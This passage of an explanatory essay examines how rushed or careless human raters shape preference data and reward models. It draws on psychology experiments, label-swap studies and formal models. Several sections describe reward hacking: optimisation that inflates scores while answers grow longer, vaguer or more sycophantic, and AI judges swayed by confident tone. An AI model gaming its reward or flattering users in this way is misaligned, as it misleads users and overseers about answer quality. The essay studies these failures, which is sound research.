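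Participants' choices matched the dataset's original labels 59% of the time. Anthropic had reported a similar figure, 63%, for agreement between its raters and its own researchers. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. If one answer in every pair were better, and everyone made mistakes independently and equally often, two people who each picked the better answer 75% of the time would agree about 63% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² ≈ 0.63). But some of the disagreement probably reflects differences in taste rather than mistakes.

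The method may have changed how people read. In a pilot study, some participants complained that the mouse slowed them down, which could have tempted them to skip more than usual. Others felt that seeing only a few words at a time helped them concentrate.

### Swapped choices

In Wu's experiment with swapped answers, each of the 50 participants made 20 comparisons from the same Anthropic dataset. After four of these, participants saw only the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection. They objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, leaving 91% unnoticed, and 39 of the 50 participants never objected. Psychologists call this choice blindness. In an earlier experiment, people who chose between faces similarly defended choices they had not made.

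The reasons that participants wrote are more informative than the overall figure.

| What participants wrote after a swap | Share of swaps |
|---|---|
| An objection that this was not the answer they had chosen | 9% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer they had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Reasons that fitted the answer on the page | 21% |
| Something too vague to tell, such as "Good response. I like it" | 35.5% |

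In about a third of cases, then, participants remembered the answer they had chosen well enough to describe it, so they had evidently read it before choosing. They may have only glanced at the next page, where they had no reason to expect a different answer, but that inattention came too late to affect their choice.

The 21% whose reasons fitted the answer they had not chosen are better evidence of weak preferences. One participant chose an answer that linked Lucifer's title "morning star" to the planet Venus. After the swap, the same person praised the other answer for its specific and accurate information, although it described Lucifer as a planet. Even so, someone who trusts the page may just be following its instructions to explain what is good about the answer shown.

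Nine participants gave some direct evidence of such trust when they described the swaps in a questionnaire at the end, even though they had not objected to any at the time. They may have noticed the swaps and gone along with them, or the questionnaire may have prompted them to realise only afterwards. Wu suggests testing the stability of preferences by showing people the same pairs again a week later, which would help to separate the explanations. Participants who merely trusted the page should mostly make the same choices again, while those who had weak preferences or had barely read the answers should often switch.

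The unnoticed swaps don't imply that 91% of training labels are wrong, because developers can record a choice as soon as the rater clicks, and ordinary comparison tasks don't replace it afterwards. Participants' original choices matched the dataset's labels only 56% of the time, which is more worrying for the quality of training data.

### How much error would a developer notice?

Wu's experiment with randomly swapped labels gives some idea of how much error a developer might miss, whatever its cause. Wu took about 160,000 comparisons from the Anthropic dataset and swapped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels. Wu then trained reward models of two sizes and tested them on comparisons that kept their original labels.

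A common test of a reward model is its accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the winner the higher score. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and swapping 30% reduced it by 4.5. The average gap between the winner's and loser's scores shrank much faster. For the smaller model, it halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped, and for the larger one, when about 33% were.

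The Bradley–Terry formula helps explain the difference. If 90 of 100 raters prefer answer A to answer B, the best-fitting score difference is about 2.2. If a fifth of the votes are then swapped at random, A keeps 72 of its 90 votes and gains 2 of B's 10, for 74 in total, and the score difference drops to about 1.05. A still has the higher score, so accuracy is unchanged, but the gap has more than halved.

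A smaller gap matters if the reward for quality shrinks while the reward for something else, such as length, does not. Otherwise it need not matter, since a developer could widen the gap by multiplying all the scores by two. The correlation between length and score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. With 50% swapped, it was 0.15 on the same measure; the figure of 0.39 comes from a different measure, based on rank order. Accuracy at 50% had fallen to chance, so a developer would have noticed that something was wrong.

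Errors on close calls did the most damage. Swapping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps almost destroyed the signal, while swapping the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Hurried raters may well make most of their mistakes on close calls, but this experiment didn't test that.

Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and judged the picks with a reward model trained on the original labels. The model trained with half the labels swapped picked answers that were no better than random picks, but its own scores for them kept rising as the number of candidates grew.

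Random swaps imitate haste imperfectly because haste may bias many raters in the same direction. Wu could measure the damage from the swaps because the test comparisons kept their original labels. If the same hurried raters judge a developer's training and test comparisons, they may favour longer answers in both. A reward model that had learned to favour length would then do well on the test.

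## Do people rate differently when they have less time?

The most direct way to test whether haste changes ratings is to randomly assign people different amounts of time and compare their answers. Without random assignment, fast and slow raters may also differ in skill, interest or the difficulty of what they are judging. Psychologists have run randomised experiments using personal questions, news headlines and descriptions of other people, all of which partly resemble judging an AI system's answers.

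### Judgments under a deadline

People in a hurry seem more inclined to give answers that make them look good. Protzko, Zedelius and Schooler (2019), in *Rushing to Appear Virtuous*, asked 1,500 Americans whether ten statements about themselves were true. One was "I have never intensely disliked anyone", which sounds admirable but can't be true of many people. One group had to answer each question in less than 11 seconds, and the other had to take longer. The hurried group gave an average of 5.07 flattering answers out of ten, and the other group gave 4.72. A repeat with another 1,500 people produced averages of 4.89 and 4.61.

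The first difference amounts to about one extra flattering answer for every three people. Random clicking doesn't seem to explain it. Although that would pull the average towards 5, it would also bunch the scores around 5, and in both experiments the hurried group's scores were slightly more spread out. The true effect may be larger than these averages show, because fewer than half of the people in the slow group waited as long as they should have. Among people who followed their instructions, the researchers estimated a difference of about 0.65.

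People who could choose their own pace scored about the same as those who had to wait, which suggests that haste raised the scores, not that waiting lowered them. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Under Time Pressure, People Tell Us What We Want to Hear* (2019), Protzko comments that asking for quick answers can "make people lie to you". "Lie" may be too strong, since someone with little time may not think of the people they have disliked. A hurried rater judging whether a joke is offensive might similarly give the answer an employer seems to want, but nobody in these experiments judged anyone else's work.

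Judging news headlines is closer to what raters do, because the judgments can be right or wrong. In *Fake news, fast and slow*, Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2020) asked about 1,000 people whether each of 16 headlines from social media, half of them false, accurately described a real event. Some participants answered once, with no time limit. The others answered twice, as in the two-response experiments on the bat and the ball. For the first answer, they had 7 seconds, about the time people took to read a headline, and had to remember a pattern of dots at the same time. Then they saw the headline again and could reconsider for as long as they liked.

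Participants believed more of the false headlines at first than after reconsidering, while their belief in the true ones hardly changed. A separate group of 623 people showed the same pattern with headlines unrelated to party politics. Bago and colleagues found no sign that people used the extra time to defend what they wanted to believe, which could have made their judgments worse. Participants were more likely to believe headlines that suited their party, by about the same margin before and after they had time to think.

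A hasty first answer may also affect a more considered second one. With the neutral headlines, people who answered twice were still worse at telling true from false on their second try than people who answered once without hurrying. A developer who asks users to reconsider a thumbs-up might therefore get a less considered judgment than one who gives users time to think before asking for a rating.

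This experiment cannot separate the effect of the deadline from that of the dots. Participants believed few false headlines even with plenty of time, so some random clicking under pressure would also have raised the share they believed.

More time does not weaken every questionable preference. In *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition*, De Neys and Raoelison (2025) had people rate short descriptions of someone who either follows their intuition or reflects deeply before answering. People rated the reflective reasoner higher, even when both were described as right 95% of the time. To test whether this preference itself depends on reflection, the researchers gave some participants 12 seconds to read a description and make three ratings, or 6 seconds to make one, and made others wait at least 20 seconds. In earlier studies without a limit, participants had averaged about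 21 seconds for three ratings and 12 for one.

Participants still rated the reflective reasoner higher under both deadlines. In the most demanding study, they rated each description within 5.5 seconds while remembering a pattern, then rated it again without a time limit. When the description did not mention accuracy, the reflective reasoner led by 1.9 points on a 0-to-10 scale in the hurried ratings and by 2.8 points in the later ones.

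Raters may show the same preference for AI answers that display long, careful-looking reasoning. If they do, giving them more time won't remove the preference and could strengthen it. De Neys and Raoelison warn that AI and human advisers could both gain unearned trust by presenting their advice as carefully deliberated. However, their participants rated descriptions of people, whereas an attentive rater can check an actual chain of reasoning.

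Repetition makes statements seem truer, and this effect may not depend on haste. Nadarevic, Schnuerch and Stegemann (2021) found in *Judging fast and slow* that time pressure did not increase it. A rater who has often heard the myth that glass flows may find it just as convincing when given more time.

### Tasks in which a deadline helps

Some kinds of judgment improve under a time limit. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments* (2016), Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a given topic, and measured quality by agreement with editors' judgments. Quality improved with time limits and was highest at 25 to 30 seconds per document.

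A time limit may help by keeping workers focused, and it may do little harm because they can often tell what a document is about from a few lines. Accuracy is usually harder to judge quickly.

Lim, Larson and colleagues (*Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, 2025) wanted a time limit that would make crowd workers' pay more predictable without making the results worse. They randomly assigned 30 people to see photographs of dogs for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds and asked them to name the breed. Participants could take as long as they liked to answer after the photograph disappeared. The overall figures in the table count two very similar terrier breeds as one.

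| Viewing time | Correct answers overall | Correct answers when the dog looked small |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 88.3% | 68.8% |
| 1 second | 97.8% | 95.0% |
| 2.5 seconds | 96.0% | 88.1% |

Participants did no better with two and a half seconds than with one. Some people with the longest viewing time complained about the wait, so boredom may have made them careless, but with only ten people in each group, the dip could also be chance. Lim and colleagues cite an experiment by Walczyk and colleagues that may be more relevant to raters, who mostly work with text. In that experiment, students understood their reading better under mild time pressure and worse under severe pressure.

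Combining several people's answers removed most of the errors. Lim and colleagues repeatedly drew three participants from the same group and kept only the images on which enough of them agreed. Even when participants saw each image for only a tenth of a second, more than 99% of the resulting labels were correct, though the researchers had to drop about a third of the 250 images. This worked because participants had ten breeds to choose from, and those who got a dog wrong seldom chose the same wrong breed. But a preference comparison has only two options, so raters who are wrong always agree with each other.

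Developers can sometimes do better by spending less time on each judgment and collecting more of them. Sigurdsson, Russakovsky and colleagues (2016), in *Much Ado About Time*, asked workers which of 157 activities, such as watching television, occurred in videos about half a minute long. Workers who go through the whole list after a single viewing overlook more than workers who watch the video with one question in mind. But the single viewing takes so much less time that several workers can watch each video. If each worker notices a share r of the activities, and workers overlook things independently, then n workers together notice a share of

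1 − (1 − r)^n

If each worker has a 50% chance of finding each activity (r = 0.5), three workers would together find 87.5% of the activities. This estimate would be too high if most workers overlooked the same brief event in the background. In the experiment, workers with the full list found 76.7% of the known activities in 3.8 minutes, while workers who answered one question per viewing found 66.7% in 7.1 minutes.

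### Raters who set their own pace

In most datasets, people chose how long to spend on each item. Researchers can look for links between speed and quality, but they have to account for everything else that differs between fast and slow workers.

In *Cascading Biases*, Malaviya, Bhatia and Yatskar (2022) recorded how 73 crowd workers wrote multiple-choice questions about short Wikipedia passages. The researchers looked for six signs of shortcuts, including spending little time, typing little and copying words from the passage. Workers who showed more of these signs tended to do worse on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that includes the bat-and-ball problem.

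Malaviya and colleagues then trained models to answer the questions. For each sign, they trained one model on questions by the third of writers who showed it most, and others on the same number of questions by randomly chosen writers. They tested each model on the questions left out of its training.

| Sign of shortcuts | Accuracy after training on shortcut-takers' questions | Accuracy after training on random writers' questions |
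|---|---|---|
| Little time spent | 84.3% | 87.4% |
| Little text typed | 85.1% | 88.6% |
| Words copied from the passage | 83.8% | 86.9% |
| Similar wording from question to question | 86.9% | 86.6% |
| Combined measure | 83.4% | 86.9% |

Most of the gaps are about three percentage points, and some of that may come from how the test questions were selected. People who took shortcuts tended to write easier questions. Malaviya and colleagues set their questions aside for training, so the questions left for the test were harder on average than those left by a random split.

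The researchers built crude models that relied on tricks such as matching words or ignoring the passage. Workers who copied text or repeated themselves were more likely to write questions these models could answer, but time and typing were only weakly linked to this. Shortcuts can evidently pass from people's work into a model, but these workers were writing questions, so we can't tell from these results what a model would learn from hurried ratings.

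In a newer dataset, described in Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, three students labelled about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative or neutral in tone. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds during training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. Agreement between the students also fell, from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. These two trends alone don't show that faster labelling caused the drop in agreement.

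The timing doesn't fit the idea that faster labelling lowered the students' agreement. They sped up most between the first and second batches, when their agreement held steady. Agreement dropped most between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64, after their pace had levelled off. They were also no more likely to disagree about tweets they had labelled quickly.

Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which suggests that their attention was slipping. But the best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labels were given within a minute, and 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that coursework deadlines led the students to spread the later batches over more days. The students could not see each other's labels, but their near-perfect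 agreement within a minute raises the possibility that they were sitting together. Agreement is also an imperfect measure of quality.

Time and quality are weakly linked elsewhere as well. In Sigurdsson and colleagues' study, workers who took longer found slightly more of the activities in a video (a correlation of 0.23), but the activities they ticked were hardly more likely to appear in it (0.04).

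In *ResponseRank*, which proposes a way to learn from response times, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of comparisons of AI answers. Raters took longer over longer texts, with a correlation of 0.47 for the typical rater. They showed little tendency to choose faster when one answer was clearly better. Agreement between raters, used as a stand-in for how clear the choice was, had a correlation with response time of only −0.08 for the typical rater, and −0.05 among texts of similar length.

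### Why a quick choice can be a clear one

Raters may choose quickly because they are careless or because the choice is easy. Alós-Ferrer, Garagnani and Hügelschäfer (2016), in *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times*, call it well established that people take longer when they find two options similarly attractive. They also warn against comparing the speed of right and wrong answers from different people, because more able people may be both faster and more accurate. In their experiment, 158 students answered puzzles like the bat and the ball faster when the researchers changed them so that the first answer to come to mind was correct, and slower when the researchers removed the tempting answer.

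The drift-diffusion model, which psychologists use to analyse choices and response times together, makes the relationship precise. A rater comparing answers A and B keeps a running tally that starts at zero, rises with evidence for A and falls with evidence for B. On average the tally rises by v per unit of time, which is called the drift, but random noise with a variance of 1 per unit of time pushes it up and down along the way. The rater chooses A if the tally reaches ½ first, and B if it reaches −½ first. In this model,

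probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the drift in place of the difference in scores. The mean response time follows from it. If P is the probability of choosing A, the tally ends at an average of ½P − ½(1 − P), or P − ½. Since it rises by v per unit of time on average, the mean time must be (P − ½)/v, which works out as

mean time = tanh(v/2) / (2v)

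where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

Suppose A is slightly better than B in one comparison (v = 1) and clearly better in another (v = 3). In the first, the rater has a 73% chance of choosing A and takes an average of 0.231 arbitrary time units. In the second, the rater has a 95% chance of choosing A and takes an average of 0.151 units, about a third less.

In this model, quick choices are exactly as accurate as slow ones for any one comparison. Slow choices are less accurate on average only when we pool easy and hard comparisons, because more of the slow choices come from hard ones. With equal numbers of the two comparisons above, choices of A take 0.186 units on average and choices of B, the worse answer, take 0.219. Lim and colleagues found the same pattern in an older set of image labels made without a time limit. About 95% of the roughly 2,500 people took longer on average on the images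 they got wrong, but this doesn't show that taking longer made them less accurate.

The model can represent carelessness as boundaries closer to zero, which means the rater needs less evidence before choosing. If the boundaries are at ±a, the probability of choosing A becomes 1 / (1 + e^(−2av)) and the mean time becomes a × tanh(av) / v. The table shows the effect of halving a.

| | Boundaries at ±½ | Boundaries at ±¼ |
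|---|---|---|
| A slightly better (v = 1) | A chosen 73% of the time, mean time 0.231 | A chosen 62% of the time, mean time 0.061 |
| A clearly better (v = 3) | A chosen 95% of the time, mean time 0.151 | A chosen 82% of the time, mean time 0.053 |

Raters choose faster when the difference between the options is clearer, and those choices are more reliable. Careless raters also choose faster, but their choices are less reliable. If careful raters choose quickly when the answer is clear and careless raters always do, the two effects can largely cancel in a dataset that contains both groups. This may be one reason Kaufmann and colleagues found weak correlations.

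Ghafouri and colleagues recommend that developers monitor completion times and flag unusually fast ratings for review. Reviewing them is sensible, but automatically deleting the fastest ratings would also remove many of the clearest ones. A rater who is fast on every comparison, whatever its length or difficulty, is more concerning than one who is fast on a few.

### When haste reverses the verdict

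If the drift is constant, time pressure can shrink the majority for A but can't turn it into a majority for B. The model can represent a bias towards surface cues only if the drift changes as the rater keeps reading.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater notices only surface cues for the first 5 seconds, and that these favour B by an average of 1 point per second. After that the rater takes in the substance, which favours A by an average of 0.5 points per second. B leads by 5 points on average after 5 seconds, and A needs another 10 seconds to catch up. The average verdict is therefore B for any deadline shorter than 15 seconds and A for any longer one.

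Individual raters will differ because of noise. The table assumes the noise has a variance of 1 per second and that raters choose whichever answer is ahead at the deadline.

| Deadline | Average lead | Share of raters who choose B |
|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 5 for B | 99% |
| 10 seconds | 2.5 for B | 79% |
| 15 seconds | None | 50% |
| 25 seconds | 5 for A | 16% |

Removing the deadline might not help. If raters stop as soon as one answer is ahead by 3, almost nine in ten will choose B within the first 5 seconds, before considering the substance. To change the result, a developer would have to persuade them to keep reading.

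If a rater lacks the expertise to follow the substance, the later drift is zero, so B stays ahead on average however long the rater reads.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have randomly given raters of AI answers different amounts of time and then trained a model on each group's judgments. De Langis and colleagues tracked how people read AI answers, but let them set their own pace. Evans and colleagues collected fast and slow judgments of the same questions, but did not ask people to compare AI answers.

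For the master's thesis *Investigating the Effects of Response Times in Human-AI Communication on User Perception*, Lavnikevich (2026) varied how long an AI system seemed to take to answer, not how long people had to judge the answer. Participants saw or heard prewritten answers after 0.4 or 6 seconds and decided whether to believe them. Lavnikevich expected the long delay to make answers to complex questions more believable, and the short delay to do the same for simple questions. The two experiments, with 36 and 34 participants, each found no statistically significant evidence of this. Participants knew that half of the answers were wrong, yet believed 65% in the first experiment and 68% in the second.

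A convincing test of time pressure would have raters compare the same pairs of answers under different conditions, such as a one-minute limit, no limit, and ample time with a search engine. In some pairs, the longer or more polished answer should be the worse one. Otherwise, raters who judge by length or polish would pick the same answers as raters who judge by quality.

The researchers would also need to know how often raters change their minds for no particular reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that when ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI answers after three days, they preferred the same answer as before in only 68% of them. So if a third of raters' choices changed after an hour's thought, it would be wrong to attribute all of those changes to the extra time.

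The first stage would not be especially expensive. If 60% of hurried raters and 55% of unhurried ones prefer the longer answer, researchers would need about 1,500 independent comparisons in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At five minutes per comparison, the slower group's work would take 125 hours. Training a useful reward model on each group's judgments would probably require many more comparisons. The researchers could then use both models to score the same new answers, some of them padded with unnecessary text, and measure whether padding raises scores more with the model trained on hurried judgments.

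## How can optimisation turn a rater's shortcut into a model's habit?

A rater who likes long answers can only pick the longer of the two on the screen, but a model trained on thousands of such choices can keep lengthening all its answers for as long as its score rises. Training can therefore turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model, which could make its answers worse.

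### An illustration with one surface cue

Suppose every answer has some level of quality and some length, and the two are unrelated among the starting model's answers, so that long answers are no better on average than short ones. To put both on the same scale, we can measure them in standard deviations, the usual statistical unit of spread. If raters like length as well as quality, a reward model that fits their choices will score each answer roughly as

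score = quality + b × length

where b is how much raters value length relative to quality. At b = 0 they care only about quality. At b = 1 an extra standard deviation of length impresses them as much as an extra standard deviation of quality. Haste does harm here if it raises b. Random clicking doesn't raise it, because it weakens the apparent preferences for length and for quality about equally.

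Developers limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. If quality and length follow bell curves, and training shifts their averages by x and y standard deviations, the drift (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is (x² + y²)/2. A limit of K on the drift therefore limits the total distance, √(x² + y²), to D = √(2K). In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) prove for a similar setting that training can raise quality by at most √(2K) standard deviations.

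If b is 0, training can use the whole distance to improve quality. Otherwise the score rises fastest when length grows by b units for each unit of quality. A gain of x in quality then uses up a distance of x√(1 + b²), so

gain in quality = D / √(1 + b²)

At b = 1 the model gains 71% of the quality it would have gained from unbiased raters, and at b = 2 it gains 45%.

Extra length may also do harm, for example by wasting the reader's time. If each unit of length costs c units of true value, then

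gain in true value = D × (1 − b × c) / √(1 + b²)

Once b × c exceeds 1, training makes the answers worse. The table shows the results for D = 2 and c = 0.75.

| Weight on length (b) | Rise in score | Rise in quality | Rise in length | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 1.41 | 1.41 | +0.35 |
| 2 | 4.47 | 0.89 | 1.79 | −0.45 |

A developer who watched only the score would see the biggest improvement in the last row, where the answers got worse.

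A distance of 2 is not extreme. By a formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a developer would get about that far by having the starting model write 19 answers to each prompt and keeping the one with the highest score, a procedure known as best-of-n sampling.

The same calculation shows how raters' mild taste for length becomes a habit in the model. If b = 0.5 and raters always choose the answer with the higher combined value of quality and length, they choose the longer of two random answers from the starting model about 65% of the time. With that taste unchanged, about 81% of the model's answers are longer than the starting model's average after training over a distance of 2, and about 96% are after a distance of 4.

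The exact figures depend on the bell curves, but the direction of the change does not. Shapira and colleagues prove that a small amount of optimisation makes any trait more common if the starting model's answers to a prompt tend to score higher when they have that trait. The size of the change also depends on how much the starting model's answers vary in the trait, so training has little flattery to amplify if the model almost never flatters users.

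A single value of b is a large simplification, because real raters respond to many cues at once and the cues interact. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on the Anthropic comparisons that Wu and de Langis and colleagues also used. They found that individual features, such as length, had weak effects, but combinations of features mattered.

### Why quality can rise and then fall

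In the illustration, true value changes steadily with distance, so training that helps at first keeps helping. Researchers often find over-optimisation instead, in which quality rises and then falls.

OpenAI researchers measured this with real raters in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained several models against the same reward model, some more intensively than others, and asked raters to compare the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse. Eventually, the reward model tended to give higher scores to summaries that raters liked less. The researchers had closely trained and monitored their raters, so carelessness is not an obvious explanation.

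Gao and colleagues ruled out careless raters altogether. They let a large reward model stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They then trained smaller reward models on 100,000 comparisons labelled by these scores, holding back a tenth of them for testing. Every label was correct by construction, yet optimising against the smaller models still raised the true score and then lowered it. For best-of-n sampling, the true score followed the formula

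true score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the drift, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which means the decline set in later.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise in the score can't cause the decline by itself, at least if quality and noise both follow bell curves. Such noise only slows the improvement, as length does in the illustration when extra length does no harm. They suspect that the decline comes from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might always be better among those that raters saw, but stop being better beyond a certain length.

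A small change to the illustration produces the same curve. Suppose a little padding is nearly harmless but a lot is tiresome, so that the cost grows with the square of the added length. With b = 1 and a cost of a quarter of that square, the gain in true value is

0.71 × D − 0.125 × D²

This has the same form as the best-of-n formula. The gain peaks at about 1 when D is 2.8, returns to zero at 5.7, and is negative after that. The match doesn't show that length caused the decline that Gao and colleagues measured, since other flaws could produce the same curve.

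Optimising an imperfect score does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that overstates every score by the same amount. It still ranks all answers correctly, so picking the answers it scores highest does no harm. The paper also cites work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found that true quality can improve steadily, rise and then fall, decline from the start, or decline and then recover. In the illustration, quality declines from the start when b × c is greater than 1.

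Over-optimisation also occurs without a reward model trained on human choices. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), researchers rewarded a model for satisfying rubrics, which are checklists for grading answers. On unfamiliar medical questions, a more trustworthy score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the researchers' stand-in score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the more trustworthy score fell 22 points from its peak.

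Collecting more comparisons delays the decline. Aouad and colleagues found that the achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, provided the drift limit rises to match. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise that gain by roughly 40%. Their analysis assumes that raters make independent mistakes, so it doesn't cover a shared preference for longer answers.

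Developers can also collect fresh comparisons of the model's latest answers and retrain the reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that this slows over-optimisation but that the gains diminish with each round. Gao and colleagues calculate that it reduces the losses from unfamiliar answers but not those from noise. Retraining would not remove a preference for longer answers that the raters still hold, though some raters may change their minds after seeing very long ones.

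### Changing one feature at a time

Researchers need pairs of answers that differ in little besides one cue to find out whether raters and reward models respond to it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) created such pairs for length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite an answer to each of 100 questions to add the feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that side effects of rewriting, such as smoother prose, would not be mistaken for effects of the feature.

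Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Online workers with experience of AI tasks judged the pairs for every feature except vagueness. They had to explain their choices in writing and were paid $1 per submission. The intended rate was $15 an hour, which implies about four minutes per pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the questions were about their own field, language technology. They then tested four reward models on the same pairs.

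| Added feature | How often people preferred the edited answer | How often reward models preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Lists and structure | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Agreement with the user | About 50% | Somewhat less often than people |

Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with winning the comparison when people judged (−0.12), but clearly positively when a reward model did (+0.36).

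Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They found training comparisons in which neither answer had a given feature and added the feature to the losing answer. Further training on 500 to 1,000 of these examples per feature taught the models that an answer could have the feature and still be worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed.

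Most of this improvement came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 23 and 17 percentage points. For length it fell by only 3 points, which could easily be chance. For structure and agreement it rose by 4 or 5 points, which could also be chance. Reward models already favoured structure about as much as people did, and favoured agreement less, so pushing them further away from these features could only widen the gap.

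### The cues one by one

Researchers have studied length more than any other cue. The summarisation researchers had people make small improvements to summaries, then tested whether their reward model scored the improved versions higher. Overall, it did so 82.8% of the time, while a separate group of people preferred the improved versions 84.1% of the time. But when the improvement made a summary shorter, the figures fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. The reward model therefore favoured longer summaries more strongly than the people it was meant to imitate did.

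Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that smaller models, and models with tighter limits on drift, relied more on simple features such as length. A length penalty did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse. *One Bias After Another* (2026) notes that attempts to remove length bias often overcorrect, partly because longer answers can contain more information.

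Raters can have good reason to prefer a surface cue such as a list or heading. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, careful raters liked added structure about as much as reward models did, even though the content was meant to stay the same. A numbered list helps a reader who has several steps to carry out. It is less suitable for an argument in which each point depends on the one before, but a model trained to produce lists everywhere may still use one.

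Reward models chose the more technical answer 47.5% of the time, while people chose it only 20.9% of the time. The models did not favour jargon, but they penalised it much less than people did. In a sample of the reward models' training data, however, raters had chosen the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. Those raters may have been in more of a hurry. But answers with jargon in ordinary data may also be more detailed or more expert, and Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature stands out more when the answers differ in nothing else.

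A vague answer touches on many aspects of a question without saying much about any of them. For example, a vague answer about the benefits of exercise might be that it "supports health, and enhances well-being", while a specific one would explain how losing fat around the organs lowers inflammation. Vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so a rater checking for errors may find none. Breadth can also make an answer look thorough at a glance. The human judges in this case were experts who preferred specific answers, but raters who know less about the subject may not share that preference.

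The most direct recent evidence on confident tone comes from AI judges, which are language models that evaluate other models' answers. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) rewrote pairs of answers so that the worse one sounded certain and the better one did not. Their example of misplaced certainty is "Undoubtedly, 0.11 is greater than 0.9." Depending on the judge, the change reversed between 5.9% and 68.4% of the verdicts that had been correct. Adding citations or appeals to authority to the worse answer reversed between 3.1% and 62.5%. These figures don't measure how human raters would respond. A confident tone is useful information if a model sounds confident only when it is likely to be right, but training that rewards confidence in every answer would destroy that connection.

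The reward for agreeing with the user varies more from prompt to prompt. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user. For each question, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. As the researchers increased the number of candidates in best-of-n sampling, sycophancy increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

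So optimisation can also make a model more truthful, if the reward points that way. Nor does a reward model necessarily learn to favour whatever most raters favour. Under certain conditions, Shapira and colleagues show, what counts is the average of the raters' log-odds, which gives extra weight to lopsided votes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% do in the tenth, perhaps because the user's mistake is dangerous. The average is then

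0.9 × ln(0.6/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.01/0.99) ≈ −0.09

Because this is negative, the reward model will on average score corrections slightly higher, although the majority preferred agreement in 90% of pairs.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have a stronger effect when the person who wrote a prompt also rates the answers, as with thumbs-up clicks.

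### Answers that seem to take effort

People may also take a delay as a sign of quality. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people use a chatbot for three writing or advice tasks. All of them used GPT-4o, but the first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group. After the tasks, participants rated the replies on scales from 1 to 7.

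| Delay before the first word | Thoughtfulness | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 5.76 | 6.19 |
| 9 seconds | 6.09 | 6.44 |
| 20 seconds | 6.11 | No significant difference from the other groups |

The groups with longer delays found the replies more thoughtful, and the 9-second group found them more useful than the 2-second group did. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, about 31% took it as a sign that the AI system was thinking or processing. The delay had no detectable effect on ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding, trustworthiness or how far the replies met expectations. The result for thoughtfulness is stronger than the one for usefulness, which could fairly easily be chance given that there were seven ratings to compare.

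In NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better*, an article from the researchers' university, Tan describes a pause as "making the same response feel more thoughtful and useful". But participants wrote their own prompts, so they didn't see identical replies. Random assignment makes it unlikely that one group got much better replies by chance, but a stricter test would show everyone the same text. Lavnikevich used prewritten answers and found no clear effect of a 6-second delay on whether people believed them. The two results are compatible, since Tan and colleagues found no effect on trust either.

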